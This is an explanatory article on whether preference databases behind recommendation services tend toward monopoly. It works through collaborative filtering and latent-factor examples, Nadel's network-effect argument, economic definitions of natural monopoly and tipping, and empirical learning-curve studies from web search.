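# Network effects and monopoly in markets for data-driven recommendations

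## Preference databases and the argument that one would win

A recommendation service predicts which films, songs, books, holidays, job adverts or other items a person will like and shows them those items. Most such services rely on a preference database, which records what people bought, what they watched to the end and how they rated it. Because the recommendations draw on other people's choices, a customer may get better ones simply because many other people use the same service. Since the mid-1990s, computer scientists, economists and lawyers have asked whether this gives the largest database an advantage that rivals cannot overcome, so that one firm ends up with the whole market.

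### Filling in a table of ratings

Content filtering predicts a person's taste from descriptions of the items. Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009), in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, give the example of the internet radio service Pandora, which used trained analysts to score each song on hundreds of musical characteristics. Collaborative filtering predicts one person's taste from other people's choices and doesn't need descriptions of the items. The developers of Tapestry, an early system for sorting electronic messages and documents, coined the term "collaborative filtering". Resnick and Varian (1997), in *Recommender Systems*, preferred the broader term in their title, partly because the people who supply opinions and those who receive them may not know each other, and so hardly "collaborate".

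*GroupLens* (Resnick, Iacovou and colleagues, 1994) describes a collaborative filter built for Usenet, a worldwide system of discussion boards. Readers scored articles from 1 to 5, and the system predicted their scores for articles they had not yet opened. The paper treats prediction as filling in a table with people along one side and articles along the other, where most cells are empty.

The table in this example is small enough to work through by hand. It shows five imaginary people's ratings of five films, from 0 to 10. Ruth has not seen *Heat*, and the task is to predict how she would rate it.

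| | *Rush Hour* | *Notting Hill* | *Casablanca* | *Heat* | *Airplane!* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 9 | 7 | 1 | ? | 8 |
| Omar | 10 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Piet | 3 | 9 | 7 | 1 | 6 |
| Ines | 5 | 1 | 5 | 9 | 3 |
| Joan | 1 | 3 | 9 | 7 | 2 |

The simplest method is to find the person whose tastes are closest to Ruth's and copy that person's rating. Closeness is measured by adding up the gaps between Ruth's ratings and the other person's for the four films she has rated. For Omar the gaps are 1, 1, 1 and 0, which add up to 3. The total is 16 for Piet, 19 for Ines and 26 for Joan. Omar is the nearest neighbour and he gave *Heat* a 4, so the prediction for Ruth is 4.

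GroupLens computed a correlation between each pair of readers, from +1 (they always agree) to −1 (they always disagree), and used these correlations as weights when it combined other people's ratings. This made reliable disagreement useful too. Joan's ratings, for example, are exactly the reverse of Ruth's, so she gives a 1 where Ruth gives a 9 and a 3 where Ruth gives a 7. Joan gave *Heat* a 7, which suggests that Ruth would give it a 3.

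### The same table with two latent factors

The other main method is based on the assumption that a few hidden dimensions of taste, called latent factors, lie behind the ratings. It gives every film and every person a position on each factor instead of looking for neighbours. Two factors are enough for the table above. One runs from grave (−1) to light (+1), and the other from romance (−1) to action (+1).

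| | Grave (−) to light (+) | Romance (−) to action (+) |
|---|---|---|
| *Rush Hour* | +1 | +1 |
| *Notting Hill* | +1 | −1 |
| *Casablanca* | −1 | −1 |
| *Heat* | −1 | +1 |
| *Airplane!* | +1 | 0 |

A person's position shows how strongly they lean each way. Their predicted rating for a film is the midpoint of 5 plus, for each factor, the person's number times the film's number. Ruth's position follows from the ratings she has already given. *Airplane!* is at zero on the second factor, so her rating of 8 means her lean towards light films is +3 (5 + 3 = 8). Her 9 for *Rush Hour* then means her lean towards action is +1 (5 + 3 + 1 = 9). These numbers also match her other two ratings (5 + 3 − 1 = 7 for *Notting Hill*, 5 − 3 − 1 = 1 for *Casablanca*). Her predicted rating for *Heat* is 5 − 3 + 1 = 3. Omar, at +3 and +2, likes action slightly more than Ruth does, so copying him gave an answer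 one point too high.

Only an invented table fits this neatly. In a real one, a computer has to find the positions of films and people together, and Koren and colleagues set this out as a minimisation. Write $p_u$ for the list of numbers that places user $u$, $q_i$ for the list that places item $i$, and $r_{ui}$ for the rating that $u$ gave $i$. The system looks for the positions that make

$$\sum_{(u,i)\ \text{known}} (r_{ui} - q_i \cdot p_u)^2 + \lambda\left(\lVert q_i\rVert^2 + \lVert p_u\rVert^2\right)$$

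as small as possible. The first term is the squared error on the known ratings. The second penalises extreme positions, so that the model does not twist itself to fit every accident in the data. A common procedure goes through the ratings one at a time, compares each with the current prediction, and nudges the film and the person in whatever direction shrinks the error. Practical versions also make allowance for generous raters and popular films, much as the starting value of 5 does here in a cruder way.

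Nobody tells the computer what the factors mean. Typical models have 20 to 100 of them, and some can't be interpreted, while others are easy to recognise afterwards. When Koren and colleagues factored the ratings of Netflix customers, the strongest factor ran from lowbrow comedies and horror films at one end to dramas and comedies with serious undertones and strong female leads at the other.

The factor method uses Ruth's own ratings to determine her position on the factors, and other people's ratings to determine the position of *Heat*, which she has not rated.

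Both methods fail when there is no history to work from, which is known as the cold start problem. If a sixth film opens tomorrow, nobody has rated it, so there are no neighbours' opinions to copy and no ratings to place it on the factors. A new customer is just as hard to serve. GroupLens could not make a prediction for an article that nobody had read, and the four people who tried an early version at the University of Minnesota noticed that the predictions took a while to become useful. Content filtering does better with new films, since somebody can describe a film before anyone has watched it. A service can also shorten the wait by treating purchases and browsing as hints of taste, or by starting from a customer's age and postcode.

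Large services have since moved from the static table to sequences of events. A table shows that Ruth liked *Airplane!* but not whether she saw it last night or nine years ago. *TransX Technical Report* (Xu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at LinkedIn that takes in each member's actions, such as searches, profile views and new connections, as a chronological stream. One part of the model condenses the stream into a memory. When a request comes in, another part compares roughly 500 to 1,200 candidate items with that memory and predicts the member's response to each, such as a click. The system handles about 20,000 requests a second. *From Language to Behavior* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar design on an advertising platform at ByteDance, built on the transformer, the type of neural network behind language models. *Efficient Sequential Recommendation for Long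 Term User Interest Via Personalization* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method at Meta that compresses a user's older history and combines it with the most recent actions. Other people's records matter as much as before, because such a model learns to predict Ruth's responses from her sequence by training on everybody else's sequences and responses.

### Nadel's argument

The designers of GroupLens expected its predictions to improve as more people joined, because the system would have more data. A year later, Resnick, Zeckhauser and Avery (1995) argued in *Roles for Electronic Brokers* that services that share evaluations work best when all the evaluations are in one pool, and that competitors with private collections would be inefficient. Some of these services might therefore be natural monopolies, meaning that one firm can supply the market more cheaply than any group of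 firms. As a solution, they suggested collecting the ratings in one place and letting firms compete over how to combine them.

Mark Nadel, a lawyer at the US Federal Communications Commission writing in a personal capacity, published *The Consumer Product Selection Process in an Internet Age* in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology* in 2000 and revised it in 2001. Most of the article concerns what he called selection assistants, online services that hold detailed data on all the products in a market and help shoppers search them. A shopper can ask for a microwave oven 26 inches wide but cannot easily describe the kind of funny film they want, and Nadel saw collaborative filtering as the tool for the latter sort of purchase. He then asked whether the databases behind it would become natural monopolies through network effects, where each user gains when others join, and answered that it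 depends on many factors. The argument that they would has four premises.

1. A database with more entries is likelier to contain a close match for any given customer, other things being equal. Omar was three points away from Ruth. Among five million people, somebody would probably be nearer.

2. The more criteria customers want to match on, the more size matters. Nadel gave no numbers, but it is easy to supply some. Suppose that one person in ten meets any given criterion and that the criteria are unrelated. On two criteria, a database of 10,000 people holds about 100 matches and a database of a million holds about 10,000, so a customer of either has plenty of company. On four criteria the smaller database is down to a single match, while the larger one still has 100.

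3. Tastes in different product markets are related, so a database that combines several markets should predict better than one confined to a single market. Somebody's restaurants and films are a clue to the holidays they would enjoy. Nadel had no doubt that this was why Amazon had offered to host other retailers on its site and handle their transactions.

4. Recent purchases shift what people want next. A customer who has just watched three war films in a row may be best served by the choices of people who share her general tastes and have also just watched three war films. That is one more criterion, and it thins out the pool of matches again.

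The last two premises support the second. They are Nadel's reasons for expecting customers to match on more criteria over time, and therefore for expecting the gap between large and small databases to widen.

He did not think the outcome was settled, and he gave three reasons why a monopoly might never form.

1. A smaller database may be good enough. Once it covers enough people to give excellent results, the extra accuracy of a larger one may be too slight to matter. Nadel immediately qualified this: for a major purchase, such as a two-week holiday, people may care about small differences.

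2. Diseconomies of scale and scope may favour specialists. These are costs that rise, or quality that falls, as a database takes in more people or more kinds of product. One firm may find it impractical to evaluate every facet of every product, and a specialist could concentrate on the few that matter most to a particular group of customers and serve that group better.

3. Customers may split their purchases among several services to protect their privacy, so that no single firm sees everything they buy. Here too Nadel saw a pull in the other direction. Customers who were pleased with their recommendations might stop worrying about who held the data. And privacy rules that stopped firms from sharing data with each other could give them a reason to merge.

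He discussed only briefly how antitrust law should deal with a monopoly if one arose, through limits on bundling or a duty to share data. He also said little about the danger that people would sabotage databases by submitting false entries.

### The steps Nadel left out

All four premises are about accuracy. Together they imply that the biggest database will give the best recommendations, but a firm can have the best recommendations without taking over a market. The conclusion that it would take over depends on two further steps, which Nadel left implicit in this passage. First, people have to notice the better recommendations and choose the service because of them, rather than because of price or habit. Second, each new customer has to leave records that improve the predictions for others, so that a firm slightly ahead this year is further ahead the next. These steps complete a feedback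 loop in which more data makes recommendations more accurate, which attracts more customers, who supply more data.

People who worked on recommender systems had already described the first of these steps. Schafer, Konstan and Riedl (1999), in *Recommender Systems in E-Commerce*, examined six shopping sites, including Amazon and the music shop CDNOW, and wrote that customers return to the sites that best match their needs. They added that the customer's own effort also creates loyalty, because someone who has spent months teaching a site what they like would have to start again with a competitor, even one with identical software.

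Nadel comes close to this argument later in his article. He warns that customers used to good recommendations may refuse to give them up, which could keep out new firms even if their algorithms were better. But this barrier comes from each customer's own purchase history. He thought customers could get around it by keeping copies of their records, and he wanted public officials to teach them to do so. The loop depends on other people's histories, which a customer cannot take to a new firm.

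## What natural monopoly, network effect and winner-take-all mean

Nadel asked whether preference databases would become natural monopolies through network effects. The question combines two ideas that economists define separately. Natural monopoly concerns the cost of supplying a market, while a network effect concerns a service's value to its users. Either can exist without the other, and a market with both can still support several firms.

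### One firm at lower cost

A market is a natural monopoly if one firm can supply everything customers want for no more than it would cost several firms to supply it between them. Write $C(q)$ for the cost of supplying a quantity $q$. The condition is that

$$C(Q) \le C(q_1) + C(q_2) + \dots + C(q_k)$$

for every way of dividing the total $Q$ into smaller amounts $q_1$ to $q_k$. Economists call a cost function with this property subadditive. Some of them, including Joskow (2007), in *Regulation of Natural Monopoly*, require the single firm to be strictly cheaper, which rules out ties.

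The usual cause of a natural monopoly is a fixed cost, which stays the same however many customers there are. A film service might spend £10 million a year on software and engineers, plus £1 per customer. One firm with 10 million customers would spend £20 million, or £2 per customer. Two firms with 5 million customers each would spend £15 million apiece. Their total would be £30 million, or £3 per customer, because each firm would pay for its own software and engineers.

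In this example the cost per customer keeps falling as the firm grows, but a natural monopoly doesn't require that. Joskow gives the cost function $C = 1 + q^2$, where the cost per unit is lowest at $q = 1$ and rises after that. Supplying $Q$ costs one firm $1 + Q^2$ and two equal firms $2 + Q^2/2$ in total, so one firm is cheaper as long as $Q$ is below $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. One firm costs 2.44 and two cost 2.72 when $Q = 1.2$, but one costs 5 and two cost 4 when $Q = 2$. A single database may therefore still be cheaper than two after its cost per customer has started to rise, because a second firm would have to pay the fixed cost again. Whether there is a natural monopoly also depends on the size of the market, so a small country might have one where a large country has room for two firms.

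A firm that recommends both films and holidays needs economies of scope as well, which are gains from serving several product markets together. A firm can gain from size without having them. With another of Joskow's cost functions, $C = q_1 + q_2 + (q_1 q_2)^{1/3}$, doubling both quantities less than doubles a combined firm's cost, but supplying 8 units of each product still costs 20 in a combined firm and 16 in two specialist firms.

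Subadditive costs do not determine how many firms a market will have. Joskow points out that two firms can survive where one would be cheaper, if competition between them is weak enough for prices to cover the duplicated costs. Monopolies also arise without this cost advantage, and the textbook chapter *Natural monopoly and subadditivity of costs* (1982) mentions patents, control of an essential input, predatory pricing and cartels as causes.

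### When size improves the product

The inequality compares the cost of getting the same product from one firm or from several. With a preference database, splitting the customers between firms changes the product, because each firm has fewer people's records. Suppose the film service has no fixed cost and spends £1 on each customer, so that 10 million customers cost £10 million however many firms serve them. Suppose also that recommendations are worth £5 to each customer when based on 10 million people's records, and £4 when based on 5 million. One firm then provides £50 million of value, while two firms with 5 million customers each provide £40 million in total for the same total cost.

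This becomes a question about cost again if we hold quality fixed. If each of the smaller firms could match the larger one by spending £2 million on bought-in data or better engineers, two firms could supply the better product for £14 million, against £10 million for one. That is a natural monopoly in the original sense, though the gap has shrunk to £4 million. The size of the advantage depends on what else a smaller firm can do to improve its predictions.

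Whether the leader is ahead on cost or on quality also affects the price customers pay. Hagiu and Wright (2020), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, compare learning from customer data with the older idea that firms cut their costs through experience. In their model, the winner charges less if its costs fall but can charge more if its product improves.

### Direct, indirect and data network effects

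A network effect exists when a product is worth more to one person because other people use it. Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, describe the result as economies of scale on the demand side. The effect is direct when users want to reach each other, as on a telephone network. It is indirect when having more users attracts something else that they want, as when studios make more games for a console because more people own it.

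In Katz and Shapiro's model, a person is willing to pay $r + v(y)$ for a product, where $r$ is what the product is worth on its own, $y$ is the number of people the buyer expects on the network, and $v$ rises with $y` by smaller and smaller steps. Whom $y$ includes depends on whether the products work together. For example, $y$ covers only a telephone company's own subscribers unless it connects its lines with another company's. If the two connect, $y$ covers the subscribers of both, and someone who joins the smaller company gives up no network benefit. When all the products work together, the model has a single outcome, in which identical firms share the market equally. When they don't, it can have several outcomes, some with one firm and some with more, depending on which firms customers expect to win. Katz and Shapiro also found that firms with large networks tend to resist compatibility,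 even where society would gain from it.

In a data network effect, data from each user improves the service for others. Google Maps uses data from drivers' journeys to improve its traffic predictions for all of them, even though they have no wish to contact each other. Hagiu and Wright (2021), in *Data-enabled learning*, distinguish this from the effect of published reviews, where users inform each other directly and the firm need not learn anything. A film site can have both effects, since a review of *Heat* helps the people who read it and a rating of *Heat* helps the system estimate the film's position on each latent factor.

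Former customers count too, as Hagiu (2024), in *Feedback loops and competitive advantage*, notes. Nobody can ring a person who has given up their telephone, but a viewer who cancels a film service may leave behind ratings that go on improving its predictions. This favours established firms. Even so, Hagiu and Wright think that data network effects are usually weaker than ordinary ones, for four reasons:

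- A challenger can buy data or write a better algorithm, whereas it cannot buy a customer's friends.
- Learning may level off after a fairly small number of customers, while every new telephone subscriber is one more person to call.
- Customers seldom think about how much other people's future data will improve a service, so they are less likely to join a firm just because they expect it to win.
- The firm has to keep collecting and cleaning the data and improving its algorithms.

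Recommendation services may be an exception to the point about buying data. Hagiu and Wright say in *Is knowledge power?* that TikTok's recommendation system is much harder to compete with than most, because there is no good substitute for its record of what users like.

### Other people's data and one's own

A service's learning produces a network effect only when data from some customers improves the service for others. Hagiu and Wright call this across-user learning, and they call improvement from a customer's own history within-user learning. The prediction of Ruth's rating for *Heat* relied on both, using other people's ratings to estimate the film's characteristics and her own ratings to estimate her tastes.

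Suppose an established service would get 60 recommendations in 100 right without any data. Other people's records add 20, and a long-standing customer's own history adds 10. A new rival has the same software but fewer customers, so other people's records add only 5. Ruth, who has used the established service for years, gets 90 good recommendations in 100 there and would get 65 from the rival. Joan has used neither, so she would get 80 from the established service and 65 from the rival.

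If another million people joined the established service, other people's records might add 22 instead of 20, and both women would benefit. Ruth would still get 10 from her own history. Within-user learning is therefore not a network effect, because it doesn't depend on the number of other users. It would work in a service with a single customer, much as a smart thermostat learns the temperatures one household prefers.

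Within-user learning creates a switching cost, which is the loss a customer suffers by moving to a competitor. Ruth would lose 10 good recommendations in 100, and that loss grows as her history gets longer. This helps the established service keep Ruth but not win Joan. However, the two kinds of learning can reinforce each other. In Hagiu and Wright's model, customers who know they will face a switching cost try to choose the service that others will choose, even when every service is free.

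### Winner-take-all and tipping

A market is winner-take-all if one firm ends up with nearly all of it. Tipping is the process by which a small lead grows until that happens. Both terms describe market shares, whatever causes them.

A network effect makes tipping more likely but may not be strong enough to cause it. Many people multi-home, meaning they use several competing services at once. A viewer who watches films on two services leaves records with both, so the larger service can gain a customer without the smaller one losing any data. Differences in taste can also keep a market divided, though perhaps only when they are large. Kellogg Insight's *Why Markets Tip to One Platform (or Not)* describes laboratory markets in which one platform paid some types of player more than others. Tipping subsided only when those differences substantially outweighed the advantage of the better platform.

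### Four cases

The table applies these definitions to four simplified cases.

| | Network effect? | Natural monopoly? | Does one firm take the market? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone network | Yes, direct | Disputed | Not necessarily, if companies connect their lines |
| Film service whose accuracy has levelled off | None from further data | Only if other costs make it one | Not because of data |
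| Service that people keep because it knows their history | No | Not for that reason | No, but existing customers are hard to move |
| Shared database used by competing recommenders | Yes, and all of them benefit | Possibly for the database, not for recommendation | Possibly for the database, not for recommendation |

The telephone is the standard example of a network effect, but economists disagree about whether the American telephone system was a natural monopoly. Evans and Heckman (1988), in *Natural Monopoly and the Bell System*, used data from 1947 to 1977 and concluded that it was not. Beresteanu, in *Nonparametric analysis of cost complementarities in the telecommunications industry*, reviews the dispute. Röller used the same data with a different cost formula and reached the opposite conclusion. Shin and Ying found that costs were not subadditive at 58 local companies before the break-up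 of the national operator, AT&T, while Wilson and Zhou found subadditive costs at 66 local companies after it. According to Beresteanu, the results conflict because a proper test requires cost records from firms small enough to add up to the large one. Such firms often don't exist, so the result depends on the formula the researcher chooses. Preference databases present the same problem when nobody can observe a small firm doing the large firm's job.

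In the film example, suppose that accuracy stops improving once a firm has a million customers. In a market of 20 million people, two firms with 10 million each predict equally well, and a new customer at either firm doesn't improve predictions for the others. If the whole market had only 1.5 million people, two equal firms would each have fewer than a million customers, and the data network effect would still matter. Even after accuracy levels off, one firm may still be the cheapest supplier if software and engineers cost enough, whether or not it has a data advantage. Hagiu and Wright give smart thermostats as a real example of learning that levels off early. The devices quickly learn what a household wants, which helps to explain why Nest, the first to make them, now faces strong competition.

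If people stay with a service only because it has their history, it can keep them for years without taking over the market. When two such services split the market about evenly, switching costs keep each one's customers in place, and a lead of a few percentage points doesn't tend to grow. New customers have no history with either service, so they can choose freely. The remedy is Nadel's proposal that customers keep copies of their own records.

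The shared database is possible because data is non-rival, meaning that one firm's use of it leaves just as much for everyone else. Jones and Tonetti (2019), in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, note that each warehouse needs its own forklifts, but any number of algorithms can learn from the same million labelled images. Suppose that it costs £10 million to collect and maintain a preference database and £1 million to run a recommender that uses it. Five recommenders with a database each would cost £55 million, and each would learn from only part of the public. Five recommenders that share one database would cost £15 million, and each would learn from everybody. The database is then a natural monopoly. The recommendation service need not be one, because another recommender takes no data away from the rest and can win customers with a better algorithm. As long as every firm's new records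 go into the shared database, a recommender that wins more customers gains no advantage in data.

Resnick, Zeckhauser and Avery proposed such an arrangement for pooling evaluations in 1995. Similar arrangements exist in other industries. Jones and Tonetti mention credit bureaus, which supply many firms with the same records, and Joskow describes industries in which competing suppliers use a network that remains a regulated monopoly. Non-rivalry makes sharing possible but does not ensure it. The owner of a database can encrypt it and refuse access, and Jones and Tonetti argue that firms may hoard data if they fear that selling it would help competitors displace them.

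### Evans and Schmalensee's objection

The economists David Evans and Richard Schmalensee, in an article for the Cato Institute, object that people often infer a permanent monopoly from a network effect alone. A large firm that benefited from network effects may simply be more efficient or more inventive than its rivals. They argue that the true test is whether the winners can be dislodged, and they point to research that found frequent changes of leader among online platforms within a decade. Customers can try a new service without giving up the old one, and a network effect also works in reverse, since each departure gives others a reason to leave.

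In two examples, a company with data on millions of users lost its lead to a later entrant. In 2006 Orkut was the most popular social network in India, with detailed records on millions of users, while Facebook had no Indian users. Four years later Facebook was in the lead. When the music service Spotify opened to Americans in 2011, Apple's iTunes already had over 50 million users and records of what they had downloaded, but Spotify still overtook it.

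These cases refute the claim that a lead in data is always decisive, but they are weaker evidence against the claim that it makes a leader harder to catch. Spotify had been operating in Europe since 2008, so it already had listening records it could use to learn how songs relate to each other. It also offered streaming by subscription while Apple sold downloads, and a better kind of product can make up for worse predictions. Evans and Schmalensee accept that some online markets could be natural monopolies and that data could help to protect them, but they object that nobody had shown this.

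Jean-Pierre Dubé, Günter Hitsch and Pradeep Chintagunta show what suitable evidence might look like in *Tipping and Concentration in Markets with Indirect Network Effects*. They measure tipping as the extra market concentration that the network effect causes, which means estimating how concentrated the market would have been without it. They study the 1990s contest between two games consoles, Sony's PlayStation and the Nintendo 64. They build a model in which buyers consider both current and future games, then reduce the importance of games to see how market shares change.

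Chicago Booth's *Tipping the Balance* summarizes the study's results. In June 1997 the PlayStation had 285 games and the Nintendo 64 had 17, but Nintendo's console was cheaper. When buyers in the model cared only a little about the number of games available, Nintendo had the advantage. When they cared a great deal, the PlayStation took about 83% of the market. Overall, the network effect raised market concentration by at least 23 percentage points.

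A similar study of a recommendation service would estimate what each firm's market share would be if the leader did not have its extra data. Researchers would need to know how much accuracy that data adds and how many customers choose the service because of the added accuracy. To show lock-in, they would also need to find competitors that matched the leader on price, catalogue and software but still could not catch up.

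## How the size of a database affects accuracy

Nadel's first two premises, about closer matches and additional criteria, are claims about the learning curve, which is how the accuracy of a service's predictions changes with the amount of data it holds. He did not estimate how much accuracy improves when a database doubles in size. Simple geometry gives a first estimate.

### The distance to the closest match

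Suppose that people differ on $d$ independent criteria, each of them a scale from 0 to 1, and that the tastes of $n$ people fall evenly across all the combinations. The number of people within a short distance $r$ of Ruth is then about $c\,n\,r^d$, where $c$ depends only on $d$. With two criteria, for example, doubling the distance takes in four times the area, and so four times as many people. Ruth's closest match lies roughly where this count reaches one:

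$$c\,n\,r^d \approx 1, \quad \text{so} \quad r \approx (cn)^{-1/d}$$

The distance therefore shrinks as $n^{-1/d}$, so halving it takes $2^d$ times as many people. That is 4 times as many with two criteria, 1,024 times with ten and about a million times with twenty.

This supports Nadel's second premise only if customers reject anyone beyond a fixed distance. Suppose instead that Ruth takes the best match on offer, and that one database has 100 times as many people as another. On two criteria, the larger database's best match is ten times closer. On ten criteria, it is only 37% closer, because $100^{-1/10}$ is about 0.63. Both databases then give her a rather poor match, and she may hardly notice which one she is using.

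### Few factors instead of many criteria

The geometry assumes that the criteria are independent, but real tastes are correlated. Someone who loves one slapstick comedy probably likes others, and may well dislike slow historical dramas. A critic could describe the five films in the earlier table with dozens of adjectives, but two latent factors accounted for every rating, so $d$ is 2 for that table.

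A typical model has 20 to 100 factors, so close neighbours could still be scarce. But a factor model doesn't need them, because ratings from people quite unlike Ruth also help it to estimate the factors of *Heat*. With $k$ factors, it has to estimate $k$ numbers for the film. In an ordinary regression, the squared error from estimating them is proportional to $k/m$, where $m$ is the number of ratings, so doubling the ratings halves that error whether $k$ is 2 or 50. Each additional factor slightly increases the number of ratings needed, whereas each additional criterion in the search for a neighbour doubles it.

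A stylised formula shows where more customers help. It is an illustration, not an estimate from data:

$$\text{expected squared error} = \sigma^2 + \frac{a}{h} + \frac{b}{m}$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the irreducible error, which no amount of data removes, such as the effect of Ruth's mood on the evening she watches the film. Ruth has given $h$ ratings, and the film has received $m$ ratings. The constants $a$ and $b$ set how much error remains at a given number of ratings. The second term is the error that within-user learning reduces, and the third is the error that across-user learning reduces.

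Suppose that $\sigma^2 = 1$, $a = 10$ and $b = 20$, and that Ruth has rated 20 films. The table shows what happens if the service doubles its customers while Ruth's own history stays the same.

| | Ratings before | Error before | Ratings after | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular film | 10,000 | 1.502 | 20,000 | 1.501 |
| Rare film | 10 | 3.5 | 20 | 2.5 |

For the popular film, doubling the number of customers makes no difference that Ruth could notice. She would gain far more by rating another 20 films herself, which would reduce the error to about 1.25. For the rare film, the extra customers remove two-fifths of the error that data can remove.

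New films, like rare ones, have few ratings at first. If one customer in 100,000 rates a new release each day, a service with 10 million customers has 100 ratings after a day, while a service with a million needs ten days. The larger service therefore gets through the cold start sooner with every release. Growth doesn't always raise the average number of ratings per film, though, because it stays the same if a service doubles both its customers and its catalogue.

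The formula leaves out two effects that matter in practice. Records of one item can help predict responses to a similar one, and a rating may be more useful when the service already has a lot of data about the person who gave it.

### Following new queries at three search engines

Most measured learning curves come from web search. Here a query takes the place of the film, and the engine learns from earlier users' clicks which pages to put at the top. Researchers usually measure success by the click-through rate, the share of displayed results that people click, and often count only clicks on the top result.

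Comparing popular queries with rare ones gives a misleading picture of how accuracy rises with data. *Scale Effects in Web Search*, by He, Kannan and colleagues, analyzes browser logs of hundreds of billions of searches on two large search engines. The click-through rate was about 20% higher for queries with many earlier searches on record than for queries with few. But popular queries may be easier to answer. For example, a person who types the name of a famous site wants that site, and an engine can find it without data from earlier users.

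He et al. therefore followed the same queries over time. They chose about 8,000 queries at one engine and 10,000 at the other that had fewer than 200 clicks in the first three months but between 1,000 and 2,000 over the year. Over the first 1,000 clicks, the click-through rate rose by about two percentage points, from 67% and 71%. Most of the difference between popular and rare queries thus seems to come from how hard the queries are. The researchers also checked whether the improvement came from finding new pages. About 98% of clicks went to pages the engine had already found, and that share did not change as clicks accumulated, so the improvement came from ranking those pages better.

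A gain of two percentage points may be more important than it sounds, as He and colleagues explain. Suppose a new engine could reach 60% on rare queries with no data of its own, while established engines reach about 70%. A gain of two or three points would then be 20% to 30% of the gap between them.

In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) used internal logs from Microsoft's search engine, Bing. They took a random sample of 43,991 queries that nobody had typed into Bing in the year to January 2022, and recorded every search for them in the following year. Following the same query over time controls for differences in difficulty between queries, but the people searching for it may change. The first people to look up a news event may want to read about it, while later ones may only want to check a date and never click. The researchers therefore counted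 only the changes in click-through that came from a change in the top result. This works if past searches affect clicks only through which results Bing shows and in what order. That is a strong assumption, and the researchers describe this part of their study as more speculative than the rest.

They fitted the curve

$$r = \alpha + \beta\,\frac{n^{1-\theta} - 1}{1-\theta}$$

where $r$ is the click-through rate on the top result and $n$ is the number of earlier searches for the query. If $\theta$ is 0, the curve is a straight line. As $\theta$ approaches 1 it becomes logarithmic, so that every doubling of $n$ adds the same amount. The estimate was 0.95. With their value of $\beta$, each doubling adds roughly half a percentage point. The range of data from 300 to 1,900 searches adds 1.5 points, against about 2 in the earlier work by He and colleagues.

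The curve implies that access to Google's data would raise Bing's average click-through rate from 23.5% to 24.8%. That is an increase of about one-twentieth from more than four times as much data. Another 1,000 searches for every query would raise the rate further, to 25.0%, because they would help rare queries more. Quadrupling Bing's data would give a query with two searches only eight, whereas 1,000 more would move it far up the curve. Rare queries, those typed fewer than 100 times in a year, made up 38.7% of Bing searches.

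Learning from similar queries changes the estimate only slightly. Allcott et al. added records of the 50 queries that Bing rated as most closely related to each one in the sample. A search for a very close relative was worth about 40% as much as a search for the query itself, but few queries had a relative that close. With these records included, Google's data would bring Bing to 24.99%. He et al. were more optimistic about learning from related queries. They grouped queries whose users clicked on the same pages, and found that 1.1 billion rare queries represented only about a tenth as many distinct intentions. They also found that a larger engine can link more queries in this way, so size helps even with queries that look unique.

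On a logarithmic curve, a smaller search engine cannot catch up with a larger one by growing at the same rate. An engine with four times the data keeps a small lead of about one percentage point in click-through rate, whether the two have a thousand and four thousand searches for a query or a million and four million. In the error formula, by contrast, the term $b/m$ approaches zero for any given film, so a large and a small service converge as both grow. The logarithmic curve must flatten eventually, since a click-through rate cannot pass 100%, and Allcott and colleagues had to extrapolate for popular queries because few new queries become popular within a year.

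### Less data with the same algorithm

Researchers would like to take away some of a search engine's data and change nothing else, and observing queries as they age is a substitute for that experiment. Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues (2023), in *How important are user-generated data for search result quality?*, came close to it with Cliqz, a small German search engine. They drew 5,000 queries from a week in April 2020, in five groups by popularity. Cliqz then produced results for each query with twelve different amounts of its click data, from 0.1% to 100%, using the same algorithm throughout. Two research assistants and several hundred people recruited online rated the results for 493 of the queries, along with Google's and Bing's, without knowing which engine had produced them.

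For the most popular 5% of queries, the three engines produced results of similar quality, and Cliqz did about as well with 20% of its data as with all of it. For the other 95% of queries, which made up 74% of the traffic, Cliqz's results were clearly worse than its rivals', and their ratings were still rising when it used all its data. Similarly, as Cliqz used more data, the overlap between its top five results and Google's soon stopped growing for popular queries but kept growing for rare ones.

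Two features of the design probably exaggerate how much accuracy falls with less data. To imitate a smaller engine, the researchers multiplied the number of clicks on each page by the chosen percentage and rounded down. A page with a single click for some query therefore lost it at every level below 100%, although a real engine with half the users would have recorded about half of those clicks. This affects rare queries most. Cliqz also did not retrain its algorithm on the reduced data, which a small company would have done. Neither problem affects the comparison with Google and Bing, but the engines in that comparison differ in more than their click data.

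Klein and colleagues conclude that user data is pivotal, while the Bing estimate suggests that even Google's data would add little. These results conflict less than they seem to because Cliqz was tiny compared with Bing. It had few searches for each rare query, and each additional search helps most when there are few. Bing already had much of that gain. A newcomer's lack of data may thus keep it well behind the established engines, even if the largest engine's extra data gives it little advantage over the second largest.

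### When the service knows the person who clicks

The curves so far treat every click as equally informative. Schaefer and Sapi (2019), in *Data Network Effects*, tested whether a search engine learns more from users whose earlier searches it has recorded. They used about 80 million Yahoo searches from July 2010, made by some 29 million users and covering 67,000 queries. They counted a search as successful if the user's last click was on the top result, which excluded searches where the user tried that result and then went back to choose another.

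One study compared queries whose users had long search histories with queries whose users had short ones. Among queries that started with a success rate of 25% and received 10,000 searches, the rate rose by about 8 percentage points where histories were long and 4.8 points where they were short. In both groups, each further search helped less than the one before.

Latent factors offer an explanation. Suppose that *Heat* has just opened and two people give it a 9. If the service knows that one of them likes serious films and action, her rating is a strong clue to the film's position. If it knows nothing about the other person's tastes, his rating is much less informative. In the error formula, $b$ is smaller when the people who rated the film have long histories. Of two services with equal numbers of customers, the one whose customers had been with it longer could therefore learn about new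 films faster and serve even newcomers better. In the published version, *Complementarities in learning from data* (2023), Schäfer and Sapi warn that studies that ignore this interaction may underestimate the advantages of scale.

The evidence is observational. People who search often may look for different things from people who search rarely, and an engine might improve faster on those things for other reasons. The search histories were also short, because the data covered only a sample of Yahoo's traffic. Long histories averaged about five recorded searches, compared with about three for short ones.

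### Evidence closer to taste

The learning curve differs between search and recommendation. Most people who type the same query want much the same page, so other users' clicks are very useful for predicting which page someone wants. People who open a film service at the same moment may want quite different films. The third term of the error formula therefore dominates in much of search, while in recommendation the second term, the customer's own history, is likely to matter more.

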